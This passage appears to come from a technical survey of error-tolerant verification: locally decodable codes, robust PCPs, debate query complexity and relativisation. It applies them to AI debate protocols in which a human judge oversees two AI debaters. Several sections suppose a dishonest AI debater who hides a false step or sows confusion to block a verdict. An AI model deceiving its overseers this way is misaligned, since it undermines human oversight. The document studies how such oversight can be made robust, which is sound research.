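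For three queries, this bound is k^(3/2), which *Exponential Lower Bounds for 2-query Relaxed Locally Decodable Codes* (2026) credits to Katz and Trevisan. Later work raised it to about k², and *A Near-Cubic Lower Bound for 3-Query Locally Decodable Codes* (Alrabiah, Guruswami and colleagues, 2023) raised it to about k³. According to Saraogi, the best lower bound for a larger constant number of queries q is about k^(q/(q−2)). Codes with two queries must have exponential length, so the Hadamard code is essentially optimal for two queries. A single query is not enough for any long message, as *Relaxed vs. Full Local Decodability with Few Queries* (2025) notes.

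The shortest known three-query codes are far longer than k³. They are *matching-vector codes*, which Yekhanin introduced and Efremenko improved. The designer finds two lists of vectors, u₁, …, u_k and v₁, …, v_k, with entries modulo some number. The inner product of uᵢ and vᵢ is always 0, and the inner product of uⱼ and vᵢ for different i and j always belongs to a small set S of nonzero values. The codeword position w holds

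F(w) = Σⱼ xⱼ g^⟨uⱼ,w⟩,

where g is a fixed element of a finite field. To recover xᵢ, the decoder starts at a random w and moves in the direction vᵢ. The term containing xᵢ stays the same at each step, while every other term is multiplied by one of |S| known factors. A suitable weighted sum of |S| + 1 values cancels all those other terms. As with random lines, each query is uniform on its own, and *Undirected Multicast Network Coding Gaps via Locally Decodable Codes* (2025) gives the failure bound as (|S| + 1)δ.

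Efremenko's three-query version has length exp(exp(O(√(log k · log log k)))), which grows faster than any polynomial but more slowly than 2^(k^ε) for every fixed ε > 0. Under a mild condition on the modulus, Saraogi proved that three-query codes built from such vectors have length at least exp(Ω((log k)²/log log k)). Aggarwal and Obremski independently obtained the same limit on the vectors. This lower bound also grows faster than any polynomial, but it is far below Efremenko's length, so codes of this type might still be made much shorter. A different type of three-query code might be even shorter.

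These bounds describe how code length grows with message length, so they are little help in estimating the length needed for a single contract. The 2023 bound is k³/log⁶k times an unknown constant. If the constant were 1 and the logarithm had base 2, the bound for 1,024 clauses would be about 1,070 positions, barely more than the message itself.

Codes with a constant rate, where n is a fixed multiple of k, need more queries. For these codes, q must grow at least like log n, by the Katz-Trevisan argument. The best known constructions, by Kopparty, Meir, Ron-Zewi and Saraf, use 2^O(√(log n · log log n)) queries, which grows faster than any power of log n but slower than any positive power of n.

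Codes can be much more efficient if the decoder may get a few message symbols wrong. In *Approximate Locally Decodable Codes with Constant Query Complexity and Nearly Optimal Rate*, Mon, Moshkovitz and Oh build codes that need only a constant number of queries and are nearly as short as possible. Their decoder gets only a small fraction of the message symbols wrong, much smaller than the fraction of corrupted positions. In *High Rate Efficient Local List Decoding from HDX*, Dikstein, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) have a similar result for error rates so high that no decoder can single out one message. Their decoder instead produces a short list of candidates and runs in polylogarithmic time.

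Approximate decoding is not enough for the original contract argument, because Bob could dispute exactly the clause that the decoder gets wrong, and one wrong clause decides the verdict. But an argument that already tolerates a few wrong leaf answers could use it, because the code would reduce a large share of human mistakes to a small one.

### Decoders that may answer "don't know"

Another way to shorten a code is to let the decoder give up. Gur and Lachish (2019), in *A Lower Bound for Relaxed Locally Decodable Codes*, describe relaxed codes as ones that allow decoding failure, but not error, on a few message bits. Gur, Minzer and colleagues (2025), in *3-Query RLDCs are Strictly Stronger than 3-Query LDCs*, give a precise definition. If the codeword is intact, the decoder always returns the correct symbol. If an adversary has corrupted up to a δ fraction of it, then for every message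 symbol the decoder returns, with probability at least 2/3, either the correct symbol or "don't know". To rule out a decoder that gives up at the slightest damage, the definition also requires it to return the correct symbol, with probability at least 2/3, for roughly a 1 − 16δ fraction of the message, which is 84 per cent of the symbols when δ is 1 per cent.

One common construction attaches a short proof to each message bit, showing that the codeword agrees with it. The decoder reads the bit and spot-checks the proof. If an adversary has flipped the bit, the check will probably fail, and the decoder gives up because it can't determine the correct value.

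Such a decoder need not be smooth. As Goldberg, Gur and Saraogi (2026) point out in *Lower Bounds for Adaptive Relaxed Locally Decodable Codes*, it might always read position i when it is looking for symbol i. An adversary who corrupts that position can make the decoder give up every time, but can't make it return a wrong answer. These heavily used positions also complicate the lower-bound argument, because a random sample of the codeword will usually miss them. In the simplest case, the proof can work by trying every combination of values at those positions and keeping an answer only when all the sampled evidence agrees.

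Relaxation shortens codes considerably. With three queries, Gur and colleagues reach a length of about k², while ordinary codes need at least about k³. With a larger constant number of queries q, a construction by Ben-Sasson, Goldreich, Harsha, Sudan and Vadhan has length k^(1+O(1/q)), which is close to linear. Goldberg, Gur and Saraogi proved in *Nearly Tight Lower Bounds for Relaxed Locally Decodable Codes via Robust Daisies* (2025) that linear codes cannot do much better. Their November 2026 paper extends this to all codes, so the exponent is now known up to the constant multiplying 1/q.

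With only two queries, relaxed codes need exponential length too. Relaxation also helps little when the error rate must be very low relative to the number of queries. *When Relaxation Does Not Help* (2026) considers binary codes whose decoder chooses all its queries in advance and never fails on an intact codeword. If a decoder making q queries gives a wrong answer with probability at most 2^−(q+1), or 1/16 for three queries, the code is already an ordinary locally decodable code that tolerates somewhat less corruption. A designer can still make errors rarer by making more queries. For example, running a three-query decoder with a 1/3 chance of error four times, and accepting only a unanimous answer, reduces the chance to 1/81 with 12 queries.

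A judge who may abstain is in a similar position. The judge would ask several related questions and give a verdict only if the answers were consistent. This avoids some wrong verdicts, but a losing debater may try to create enough confusion to prevent a verdict. The 1 − 16δ condition doesn't stop this, because the adversary can choose which symbols the decoder gives up on, and Bob can choose one of those for the dispute. Bob could block a sound contract if the judge treated "don't know" as a reason to reject it, while Alice could hide a bad clause if the judge ignored "don't know" answers. The safest rule is probably to send these cases for a fuller review, which takes more human time.

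### Where the bounds stand in December 2026

| Kind of code | Best known construction | Proved minimum |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, 2 queries | length 2ᵏ | length exponential in k |
| Ordinary, 3 queries | length exp(exp(O(√(log k · log log k)))) | length about k³ |
| Ordinary, constant q above 3 | length above every polynomial | length about k^(q/(q−2)) |
| Ordinary, constant rate | 2^O(√(log n · log log n)) queries | about log n queries |
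| Relaxed, 3 queries | length about k² | length k^(1+c), for a small constant c |
| Relaxed, large constant q | length k^(1+O(1/q)) | length k^(1+Ω(1/q)) |
| Relaxed, constant rate | about (log n)² queries | about log k/log log k queries |

The largest gap is still for ordinary codes with three queries. The AI-written proofs that OpenAI released in October 2026 do not address it. An index of them, the *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), lists 40 groups of results in theoretical computer science, none of them about locally decodable codes. AI has contributed to related results, though. ChatGPT 5.5 supplied the main idea for the key step in Saraogi's proof, and GPT-6 Astra helped strengthen a theorem in *A Short Proof and Generalization of the Rainbow Cycle Theorem* (2026), according to the paper's AI statement.

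That last paper concerns *locally correctable codes*, whose decoders can recover any symbol of the codeword as well as any symbol of the message. In November 2026, Janzer and Manohar proved that binary linear codes of this kind that use three queries must have length at least 2^Ω(√k), which Reed-Muller codes already achieve (report listed by the research archive ECCC, 2026). Local correctability could matter in a debate because if Bob may challenge any line of an encoded argument, including the redundant ones, the judge needs this longer kind of code.

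### What the parameters would cost in a debate

The table below illustrates these parameters with the contract. The encoded version uses the Reed-Muller code with two variables and p = 97, and the decoder reads a whole line.

| Code parameter | Meaning in a debate | Original contract | Encoded contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Message length k | Leaf questions in the argument | 1,024 | 1,024 |
| Codeword length n | Questions the judge might ask | 1,024 | 9,409 |
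| Queries q | Human answers per verdict | 1 | 96 |
| Alphabet | Possible answers to each question | 2 | 97 |
| Corruption δ | Share of questions people may get wrong | 0 | 2% |
| Failure probability η | Chance of a wrong verdict within that limit | 0 | at most 7.4% |

If people err on 1 per cent of the questions, δ has to be 2 per cent, because Irving's protocol lets Bob rewrite another 1 per cent. Drawing three random lines and taking the majority would reduce the failure probability to about 1.6 per cent and require 288 human answers. Checking every clause once would require 1,024. The advantage grows with the length of the contract, because the number of queries in this code grows only as the square root of k.

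People answer only the questions the judge draws, so a longer codeword does not by itself give them more work. It also does not make their error rate harder to measure, because the number of test questions needed depends on the error limit, not on n. Length becomes a problem if Alice has to write down a predicted answer for every position, which would be impossible with a Hadamard encoding of the contract. With relaxed codes that use a constant number of queries, the transcript would be only slightly longer than the original.

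All of these overheads apply only if people can answer the redundant questions. In the encoded contract, most positions are values of a polynomial at points such as (31, 8), and a lawyer who can judge clause 17 has no opinion about those values.

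## Writing the argument as a robust probabilistically checkable proof

Alice can also put the redundancy into what she writes. Unlike lawyers, she can compute as many redundant symbols as she likes from a transcript she already has. The judge then only reads symbols, so the human errors to guard against are misreadings.

Radhakrishnan and Sudan (2006), in *On Dinur's Proof of the PCP Theorem*, describe a probabilistically checkable proof, or PCP, as a proof that a checker can test by reading very few bits, and note that rewriting an ordinary proof this way makes it only modestly longer. In the precise definition given by Ben-Sasson, Goldreich and colleagues (2004) in *Robust PCPs of Proximity, Shorter PCPs and Applications to Coding*, the checker tosses coins, and the outcome fixes a list of q positions to read and a rule D for accepting or rejecting the bits found there. If the claim is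 true, some proof passes whatever the coins show, and if it is false, every possible proof passes with probability less than s, the *soundness error*.

### How one false step spreads

Alice's transcript for the original contract argument contains 1,024 answers and 1,023 AND gates that combine them two at a time. Suppose one answer is "no", and Alice reaches the verdict "safe" by writing the wrong output for a single gate. A judge who checks one random gate finds the error with probability 1/1,023.

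The judge now picks a random set of gates and runs a combined check, which fails if the set contains an odd number of false gates. If at least one gate in the transcript is false, the check fails for exactly half of all sets. To prove this, we fix one false gate and pair each set with the set that differs from it only in that gate. The two sets' counts of false gates differ by one, so exactly one of the counts is odd.

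The redundant symbols let the judge perform a combined check without reading every gate in the set. A gate with inputs x and y and output z is correct if z + xy is 0 modulo 2, and false if it is 1. Adding this up over a set S of gates gives

Σ z + Σ xy, modulo 2,

which is 1 exactly when S contains an odd number of false gates. Alice writes one table with the parity of every set of values in the transcript, which is a Hadamard codeword, and a second table with the parity of every set of products of two values. The judge needs one parity from each table and reads each with the two-query Hadamard decoder, so a combined check takes four bits. Ten checks with fresh random sets miss a false gate with probability 1/1,024. The judge treats the known answers and the final output "safe" as further steps to check in the same way.

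A dishonest Alice could fill the tables with symbols that don't come from any transcript, so the judge also tests the tables for consistency. In the first table, the parities of two random sets must add up to the parity of the elements that belong to exactly one of them. The product of two entries in the first table must also match the corresponding entry in the second. Tables that usually pass these tests are close to genuine ones, and the decoder corrects the remaining differences.

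This proof is far too long to write, since the number of entries in the second table has hundreds of thousands of digits. Shorter PCPs use polynomials or Irit Dinur's gap amplification method. Each round of gap amplification roughly doubles the fraction of checks that fail and lengthens the proof by a constant factor. Starting from one failure in about a thousand, it takes around ten rounds to reach a constant fraction. If every round made the proof ten times longer, it would be ten billion times its original length after ten rounds. Designers of short PCPs therefore start from a proof whose failing fraction is already fairly large, so a few rounds are enough.

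*Classical Adversarial Fault-Tolerance and PCPs* (2026) obtains such a starting point from computations that tolerate faults placed by an adversary. It turns a circuit into a set of local checks of almost linear size n. If the claim is false, every written proof fails at least a 1/polylog(n) fraction of the checks. This directly links tolerating errors to being easy to check, although the faults are in a machine's steps rather than in human judgement.

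### Robust soundness

One misread bit makes the four-bit check above give the wrong result, because it turns an odd sum into an even one. Reading more bits does not help by itself, since one misread bit also reverses the result of a parity check on 200 bits.

Ben-Sasson and colleagues define a stronger property, *robust soundness*. Call the bits that the checker reads its view. A PCP has robustness r if, for every false claim and every proof,

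Pr[the view is within a fraction r of one that D accepts] < s.

Suppose the checker reads q = 200 bits, with r = 0.1 and s = 1/2. For a false claim, more than half of the time the view differs from every acceptable view in at least 21 bits. Misreading 20 bits cannot make such a view acceptable, even if an opponent chooses which bits after seeing the coins. If the judge misread each bit independently with probability 5 per cent, more than 20 of the 200 would be wrong only about 0.1 per cent of the time. A robustness r below 1/q adds nothing to ordinary soundness, because it allows for less than one misread bit.

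The definition protects only against accepting false claims. A single misreading can still make the judge reject a true claim, because D may accept a view only if every bit is right. The judge can avoid this by accepting any view within 10 bits of one that D accepts. The judge will then still accept a true claim after 10 misreadings. A typical view of a false claim is at least 21 bits from any view that D accepts, so after 10 misreadings it is still at least 11 bits away and the judge rejects it. The 200-bit view therefore tolerates errors in 5 per cent of its bits for both true and false claims, half of what the robustness figure might suggest.

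One way to make a PCP robust is to encode symbols from a large alphabet with an error-correcting code. Suppose the checker of an ordinary PCP reads two such symbols. Alice writes each symbol as a 100-bit codeword, and any two different codewords differ in at least 42 places. The new checker accepts two valid codewords if the original checker would accept the symbols they encode.

If the claim is false, the old rule will usually reject the symbols whose codewords are nearest to what Alice wrote. Making the view acceptable then requires changing at least one of the two blocks into a different codeword. Every codeword except the nearest is at least half the code's distance away, so the change takes at least 21 bits, which is the robustness in the example. With q symbols instead of two, the same method gives a robustness of order 1/q. Ben-Sasson and colleagues get constant robustness even though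 their construction reads many bits. They group the bits into bundles that the checker always reads together, and show that a false claim makes a constant fraction of the bundles wrong.

### Proofs about records too long to read

An ordinary PCP checker can read the whole claim without those reads counting as queries, and in the contract example the claim includes all 1,024 answers. A *PCP of proximity* counts those reads too. Its checker reads a short statement in full and can query two strings, a long record and a proof. If the record satisfies the statement, some proof always passes. If the record differs from every satisfying record in more than a certain fraction of positions, the *proximity parameter*, the checker rejects with good probability whatever the proof contains. The definition does not constrain the checker when the record is only slightly wrong. Dinur and Reingold (2006),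 in *Assignment Testers*, independently introduced the same kind of object under another name.

Suppose the record describes a large network in which each node has only a few links, and the statement is that the nodes can be coloured with three colours so that linked nodes always differ. Without a proof, a tester has to read a constant fraction of the network. If a proof lists a colour for every node, the checker can pick random links and compare the colours at their two ends. This takes about 1/δ readings, where δ is the proximity parameter, however large the network is.

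The contract is a harder case. A record with one "no" among 1,024 answers differs from a perfect record in only 0.1 per cent of positions, so a checker with a proximity parameter of 1 per cent may miss it. If M is robust, a false conclusion is easier to catch, because the true record differs in many answers from every record that would lead M to that conclusion. Interactive versions of these proofs can then serve as spot checks on human answers.

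Ben-Sasson and colleagues proved two limits that apply to general statements about circuits. To have a 1/2 chance of rejecting a record that is just over 1 per cent wrong, a checker has to read at least about 50 bits, because with fewer it would too often miss every wrong entry. For some of these records, changing on average at most about 1 per cent of the bits it reads would also be enough to make it accept. A checker that detects slight damage to a record can therefore tolerate misreading only a small share of the bits.

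### Composing proofs

Ben-Sasson and colleagues introduced robustness to reduce the number of readings, not to protect against misreading. Their method, *composition*, combines a robust outer proof with an inner PCP of proximity. Suppose the outer proof has the 200-bit view described above. For every outcome of the outer coins, Alice adds an inner proof that the 200 selected bits satisfy rule D. The judge then proceeds as follows.

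1. Toss the outer coins to find the 200 positions and the rule D, but do not read the bits.
2. Run the inner checker with D as the statement and the 200 bits as the record, reading only the few bits it asks for.
3. Accept if the inner checker accepts.

This works if the inner proximity parameter is no larger than the outer robustness. For a false claim, the 200 bits are usually more than 10 per cent away from anything D accepts, so an inner checker with a proximity parameter of 10 per cent must reject them with good probability. Without robustness, the bits might be one change away from acceptance, and the inner checker could miss the problem. If the checker at each layer detects a false claim with probability 1/2, the composed checker detects it with probability at least 1/4. Nine independent repetitions reduce the chance of missing it to at most about 7.5 per cent.

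The composed proof is only as robust as its inner proof. If one misread bit can change the inner checker's verdict, it can also change the final verdict, even if the outer proof alone would have tolerated twenty misread bits. To protect against misreading, a designer would have to stop composing while the checker still reads many bits, or use a robust inner proof.

Using fewer layers of composition also preserves more of the detection probability. Earlier algebraic proofs of the PCP theorem use composition at least twice, and Dinur's proof uses it about log n times. Amireddy and colleagues (2025) gave the first construction with a single composition step.

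### Length, readings and robustness in late 2026

PCP researchers usually state their results for circuit satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether some input makes a circuit of n gates output 1. This is a standard problem for NP, the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly. A checker can read just three bits of a polynomial-length proof and reject a false claim with probability almost 1/2. Later researchers tried to make the proofs shorter.

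In 2004, Ben-Sasson and colleagues asked whether a proof of length n times a power of log n could work if the checker made only a constant number of queries. Ben-Sasson and Sudan's work, combined with Dinur's gap amplification, later achieved this. Park and Fan (2026), in *Zero Knowledge for Free up to Linear Query Bounds*, confirm that the shortest known constant-query PCPs still have length of this form. Proofs of length proportional to n exist if the number of bits the checker may read is a small power of n.

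Bafna, Minzer and Vyas (2024), in *Quasi-Linear Size PCPs with Small Soundness from HDX*, reduced the number of symbols read to two and the soundness error to an arbitrarily small constant. They used a technique from distributed computing that lets most processors in a network exchange messages reliably even when some have failed. Gur and colleagues built their relaxed codes from PCPs of proximity with three queries, a constant-size alphabet and a small soundness error.

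| Source | Proof length | Symbols read |
|---|---|---|
| Polishchuk and Spielman, 1994 | n · polylog n | n^o(1) |
| Ben-Sasson and colleagues | n · exp(o((log log n)²)) | o(log log n) |
| Ben-Sasson and colleagues | n · exp((log n)^ε) | O(1/ε) |
| Ben-Sasson and Sudan; Dinur | n · polylog n | 2, or a larger constant for a small soundness error |
| Bafna and colleagues | n · polylog n | 2, for any constant soundness error |
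| Gur and colleagues, for proofs of proximity | n · polylog n | 3 |

The entries of 2 and 3 count symbols that may each be many bits long. Encoding the two symbols of Bafna and colleagues as in the 100-bit example would give a robustness of about 10 per cent without making the proof much longer, but the codewords would have to be long enough to give each symbol in the alphabet a different one. Asymptotically, a proof can therefore combine near-linear length, a constant number of readings and constant robustness.

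A constant number of queries can still be enormous. Park and Fan built a PCP that reveals nothing except that the claim is true, and used Dinur's method to reduce the number of queries to a constant. With the constants from Dinur's analysis, that number is at least 10¹³, which would take a person reading one bit per second more than 300,000 years.

*Multi-Prover Interactive Proof Systems with Leakage* (2026) describes a PCP with a much smaller soundness error, one over a polynomial in n, but its number of queries grows as a power of log log n and its alphabet grows almost as fast as a power of n. The *sliding scale conjecture* is that a constant number of queries can achieve such an error with an alphabet of polynomial size. The *OpenAI Math Collection* of October 2026 includes a near-linear PCP theorem for PPAD, a class of search problems, but no linear-length PCP for NP appears in its headings.

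### Which human errors this covers

Some misreadings are harmless even without robustness. If every judge misreads a symbol in the same way every time, the effect for a false claim is the same as if Alice had written a different proof, and ordinary soundness already covers every proof she could write. Robustness is needed when the misreading varies from check to check, for example because a judge is tired or the neighbouring symbols are confusing.

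For a true claim, consistent misreadings do matter, and the 10-bit allowance helps. If judges misread 1 per cent of positions and the checker reads all positions equally often, a view contains two misread bits on average. By Markov's inequality, at most 18 per cent of views contain more than ten.

Robustness does not protect against a judge who applies the wrong acceptance rule. In the example with parity tables, suppose the judge runs the consistency tests correctly but always passes the combined check on the gates. Alice can then write consistent tables for a transcript with one false gate. The tables fail only the check that the judge gets wrong, so repeating the checks never exposes her. In general, if a judge wrongly accepts a fraction γ of all possible checks, the probability of rejecting a false claim can fall from 1 − s to 1 − s − γ. If s = 1/2, a judge who wrongly accepts half of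 the checks may never reject a false claim.

People would also find the encoded proof unreadable. An entry might give the parity of an arbitrary set of a thousand gate values, and a lawyer could learn nothing about the contract from it. A person could only compare symbols by a fixed rule, which ordinary software does faster and with far fewer errors. In a sensible design, software would check the proof and people would answer only the leaf questions.

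Robustness to misreading is then of little practical use, because software rarely misreads. The encoding also does not check the leaf answers, because the PCP theorem fails for computations that consult an arbitrary oracle. It could still help with the ordinary steps of M, since random readings expose a false gate even if nobody knows where it is, whereas a debate needs Bob to find it.

### Debate query complexity

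A debate can require the judge to read even fewer bits than a robust PCP does. Brown-Cohen and colleagues define the *debate query complexity* of a function as the smallest number of bits of the input and transcript that a judge must read to reach the right verdict, however the dishonest debater plays. They give an upper bound of log₂(s) + 3 bits for a circuit of s gates, which is about 23 bits for a million gates.

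They also proved that the functions a debate can decide with a number of readings proportional to log n are exactly those in PSPACE/poly. These are the problems a computer can solve with polynomial amounts of memory and advice for each input length, and they include everything that efficient debates can decide. To compress a debate whose judge does a lot of work, the debaters apply the same protocol to the judge's computation, so that a new judge checks only one step.

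The number of readings cannot fall much further. A judge who reads q bits, choosing each position based on the bits already read, can reach fewer than 2^q positions over all possible debates. If the verdict can depend on any of n input bits, q must be at least about log₂ n, or 20 for a million bits. Choosing positions at random saves at most about three readings if the judge has to be right two thirds of the time. A PCP checker needs only a constant number of readings because those of the input are not counted. A PCP of proximity counts them, but its checker may miss small errors in the input.

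Brown-Cohen and colleagues assume that the judge reads every bit correctly and applies the right rule. In the 23-bit example, 20 of the bits name the gate that Bob disputes. A judge who misreads one of them inspects a different gate, which is probably correct, so Alice wins. With a 1 per cent chance of misreading each bit, the judge makes at least one mistake in the 23 bits about 21 per cent of the time. At the same error rate, the chance of more than ten mistakes in the robust 200-bit view is below 1 in 100,000. But one such view exposes a false claim only half the time, so the judge must read ten views, or 2,000 bits, to reduce the chance of missing it to about 0.1 per cent.

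The fewer readings the judge makes, the more each one affects the verdict, but tolerating mistakes requires that no small group of readings can decide it. A debate with a competent Bob can add this tolerance with fewer readings than a PCP, since only the last 23 bits need protection. If the interface displays each of these bits 21 times and the judge takes the majority for each, the judge makes 483 readings, and no ten misreadings can change the verdict.

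The displayed copies do not correct a wrong human answer to a leaf question. The judge may read "acceptable" correctly all 21 times even though the lawyer who gave that answer misjudged the clause. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open how such questions about human values would affect the number of readings, and what would change if the judge were itself an opaque system such as a large language model.

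## Why human judgement cannot be encoded like a polynomial

A lawyer cannot supply the value of a polynomial at (31, 8), so the encoded contract needs a different kind of redundant question. The theory of self-correction is a natural place to look, because it shows how to repair some functions that nobody has deliberately encoded.

### Repairing a faulty program

In 1990, Blum, Luby and Rubinfeld asked whether to trust a very fast program that computes a function but may have faults. They showed that for some functions, a user can get the right answer on every input as long as the program isn't wrong too often on average.

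Suppose a program multiplies by 7 modulo 101, but gives wrong answers on five of the 101 inputs, including 20. Running it on 20 again only repeats the mistake. Instead, the user picks a random number r, runs the program on 20 + r and on r, and subtracts the second answer from the first. If r is 63, the program returns 76 for 83 and 37 for 63, and the difference is 39, which is the correct value of 7 × 20 modulo 101. As with the Hadamard decoder, each of the two inputs is individually uniformly random, so the chance that the program is wrong on either is at most 10 in 101. The method therefore works at least 90 per cent of the time on any input, and repeating it makes it more reliable.

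Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare also describe a test for such faults. The user picks random inputs r and s and checks whether the answers for r and s add up to the answer for r + s. If the program differs from every linear function on at least a fraction δ of inputs, it fails the test at least 2δ/9 of the time. For δ = 5 per cent, about 270 tests have a 95 per cent chance of exposing the problem. The test requires no answer key, which would be a great advantage in measuring human error. However, a program that always multiplies by 8 instead of 7 passes every test, because its wrong answers are consistent with one another.

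### Random questions about a clause

Self-correction relies on a property called *random self-reducibility*. In *On the Random-Self-Reducibility of Complete Sets*, Feigenbaum and Fortnow say a function f has this property if an efficient procedure can turn any input x into several random inputs and compute f(x) from the values of f at those inputs, succeeding for at least 3/4 of its possible coin tosses. The distribution of each random input may depend on x only through its length.

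To encode the question "is this termination clause fair?", a designer would have to turn it into several questions that each look like a random question about contracts. A lawyer who saw only one of them could not tell which clause was in dispute, but the answers together would have to settle whether it was fair. Multiplication allows this because, for a random number r, subtracting 7 × r from 7 × (20 + r) gives 7 × 20. Clauses cannot be added in a comparable way. The designer might put the termination clause next to a random clause and ask whether the two are fair together. If the random clause is fair, the answer settles the dispute, but the lawyer still has to read the termination clause and can misjudge it as before.

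In *Lower bounds on random-self-reducibility*, Feigenbaum, Kannan and Nisan (1990) proved that random yes-or-no functions have no random self-reductions, even of a quite general kind. Mathematical structure does not guarantee a random self-reduction either. Feigenbaum and Fortnow showed that if an NP-complete problem, one of the hardest in NP, had one that chose all its questions in advance, the polynomial hierarchy would collapse to its third level. Most theorists believe this hierarchy of complexity classes does not collapse. Bogdanov and Trevisan, in *On Worst-Case to Average-Case Reductions for NP Problems*, reached the same conclusion for a broader class of self-correctors. Human judgement is neither random nor NP-complete, so these theorems don't establish whether it has a random self-reduction, but nobody has found a rule for fairness that works like the one for multiplication.

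### Where the proof of IP = PSPACE breaks

Interactive proofs have the same difficulty. In these proofs, one powerful but untrusted prover answers a weak verifier's random questions. The verifier must accept a true claim with probability above 2/3, and a false one with probability below 1/3 whatever the prover does. Shamir proved that IP, the class of problems with such proofs, equals PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory.

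This example shows how the proof works. A customer either buys a warranty (x = 1) or doesn't (x = 0), and then the supplier delivers on time (y = 1) or late (y = 0). Alice claims that the customer can guarantee a fair outcome whatever the supplier does. Suppose for now that fairness follows a known formula, "x or y". The verifier rewrites it as the polynomial h(x, y) = x + y − xy, which matches the formula when x and y are 0 or 1 but is also defined for other numbers. All arithmetic is modulo 11.

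1. Alice sends the polynomial g(x) = h(x, 0) · h(x, 1), which simplifies to x. The verifier checks that g(0) or g(1) is 1, meaning that one of the customer's choices leads to a fair outcome in both cases.
2. The verifier picks a random value for x, say 7, and asks Alice to justify g(7) = 7. She sends k(y) = h(7, y) = 7 − 6y, and the verifier checks that k(0) · k(1) = 7.
3. The verifier picks a random value for y, say 4, and works out h(7, 4) from the formula. The result is 5 modulo 11, which matches k(4), so the verifier accepts.

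If Alice sends a wrong polynomial, it agrees with the right one at no more than two of the 11 values. So she will probably have to lie again in the next step, and so on until her lie conflicts with the verifier's own calculation. Real proofs use a much larger prime, so she almost never escapes detection, and they add extra steps to keep the degrees low.

If H is a lawyer who judges each outcome, rather than a formula, Alice can still carry out the first two steps. She can ask the lawyer about all four outcomes and find the polynomial that fits the answers. In the third step, however, the verifier needs H(7, 4), and a lawyer cannot say whether an outcome is fair when "bought the warranty" equals 7. If the verifier asks Alice for the value, she can give whatever number makes the check succeed.

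The verifier could calculate the value from the lawyer's answers to ordinary questions. For n yes-or-no features, Feigenbaum and Fortnow give the polynomial as

h(x) = Σ_y δ_y(x) H(y),

where y runs over all 2ⁿ combinations of features, and δ_y is a polynomial that equals 1 at y and 0 at every other combination. With two features this takes four answers, but with 20 it takes more than a million.

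This calculation would not correct human mistakes either. If the lawyer wrongly calls the outcome (1, 1) unfair, the polynomial becomes x + y − 2xy, which differs from the correct one at 100 of the 121 points. A code repairs damage to the codeword, but the lawyer's mistake is in the message before it is encoded, so the polynomial encodes the wrong judgement.

### Relativisation and the second debater

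A theorem *relativises* if it stays true when all parties can consult the same black box, whatever answers the box gives. The proof that IP = PSPACE does not relativise, because the verifier has to evaluate the box at points where the box has no values. Chen and colleagues cite a claim by UK AISI's alignment team that a result about interactive proofs must relativise to be relevant to AI safety. The reason is that a verifier can ask people questions but cannot write out their judgement as a circuit.

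The team offers this as a heuristic, and someone may find a useful exception. It applies when the verifier depends on something like human judgement, not when an ordinary program can check the result. Relativising is also not enough, because a black box that everyone shares can represent the limits of human intuition but not the limits of what the AI systems know.

Adding a second prover with opposing interests makes the result relativise. In the warranty example, Alice chooses x (the customer should buy the warranty), Bob chooses y (the supplier will deliver late), and the lawyer judges whether a late delivery under warranty is fair. If both play perfectly, Alice wins exactly when her original claim is true. The lawyer only judges a situation that could really occur, so the method works for any H. Irving and colleagues used this method with more rounds to prove that debate covers all of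 PSPACE.

Competition also removes the need for polynomials in NEXP, the class of problems whose solutions may be exponentially long. Two provers who cannot communicate can convince a verifier of NEXP claims, but the proof of this result uses polynomial encoding and does not relativise. Competing debaters can convince a verifier of NEXP claims relative to any oracle if they can cross-examine each other with resets.

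Chen and colleagues object that this approach relies on two equally able AI systems with the right incentives, at least one of which tells the truth. The approach also loses the error tolerance that made polynomials attractive, because the debaters again choose which question the lawyer answers.

### What random oracles rule out

A general method is impossible without a second prover. Chang, Chor and colleagues (1992), in *The Random Oracle Hypothesis is False*, proved that IP and PSPACE differ for almost all oracles. They considered whether the oracle's answer is "yes" for an odd number of the questions of a given length, so changing any single answer reverses the result.

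The same reasoning applies to the original contract argument. Suppose all 1,024 clauses are acceptable, and a verifier who asks about 20 of them accepts this claim with probability above 2/3. There must be at least one clause that the verifier has no more than a 20/1,024 chance, or about 2 per cent, of asking about. If that clause were bad, a dishonest prover could behave exactly as an honest one would if it were good. The verifier would notice a difference only by asking about that clause, and so would accept the false claim more than 64 per cent of the time. To bring this error rate below 1/3, the verifier must have at least a 1/3 chance of asking about each clause, which takes at least 341 questions on average. No amount of conversation with the prover changes this number. In a debate, Bob tells the judge which clause to look at, so one question is enough.

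Chiesa and Liu (2020), in *On the Impossibility of Probabilistic Proofs in Relativized Worlds*, extended such limits to PCPs using a random oracle, which answers every question according to an independent coin toss made in advance. Without an oracle, a PCP checker can verify a computation of t steps in time that grows only as a power of log t, apart from the time needed to read the input. Chiesa and Liu proved that when the computation consults a random oracle, no PCP checker can in general be substantially faster than running all t steps. If the claim concerns a hidden solution of length t, the checker also cannot succeed by reading only a vanishing fraction of t symbols, even if it may ask the oracle many more than t questions.

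Barbara, Chiesa and Guan (2024) showed in *Relativized Succinct Arguments in the ROM Do Not Exist* that cryptography does not solve this problem for random oracles, even though it only has to stop provers with limited computing power. In their proof, the cheating prover runs the honest prover's program but reverses the oracle's answer to one question. In the contract example, the cheater would run the honest program as if the one bad clause were good and send the verifier the result. A verifier who rarely asks about that clause will usually accept. Cheating this way takes no more computing power than being honest and does not require breaking any cryptography.

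A random oracle is an extreme case, which Chiesa and Liu call "maximally unlearnable". Their result for hidden solutions still holds for oracles up to a statistical distance of about 12 per cent from random, but human judgement is surely much further from random. For example, a lawyer who rejects one hidden fee will probably reject a similar one. These theorems therefore rule out a method that works for every possible H, but not one that uses some regularity in human judgement. They also concern computations whose result can depend on every answer, so they don't rule out a method that works only for robust computations.

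### When the oracle is a polynomial

In July 2026, Chen and colleagues proved that a single oracle query is enough if the oracle is a low-degree polynomial, even if the computation is not robust.

Suppose the oracle is O(x) = x² modulo 101, and M asks it about 5 and 8, getting 25 and 64. Alice encodes the questions in the polynomial G(z) = 3z + 2, so that G(1) = 5 and G(2) = 8. She computes F(z) = O(G(z)) = 9z² + 12z + 4, which encodes the answers in the same way. She sends the judge a cryptographic commitment to each polynomial, a short string that prevents her from changing it later. She also sends a short cryptographic proof that M reaches the claimed result if its questions are G(1) and G(2) and the answers are F(1) and F(2).

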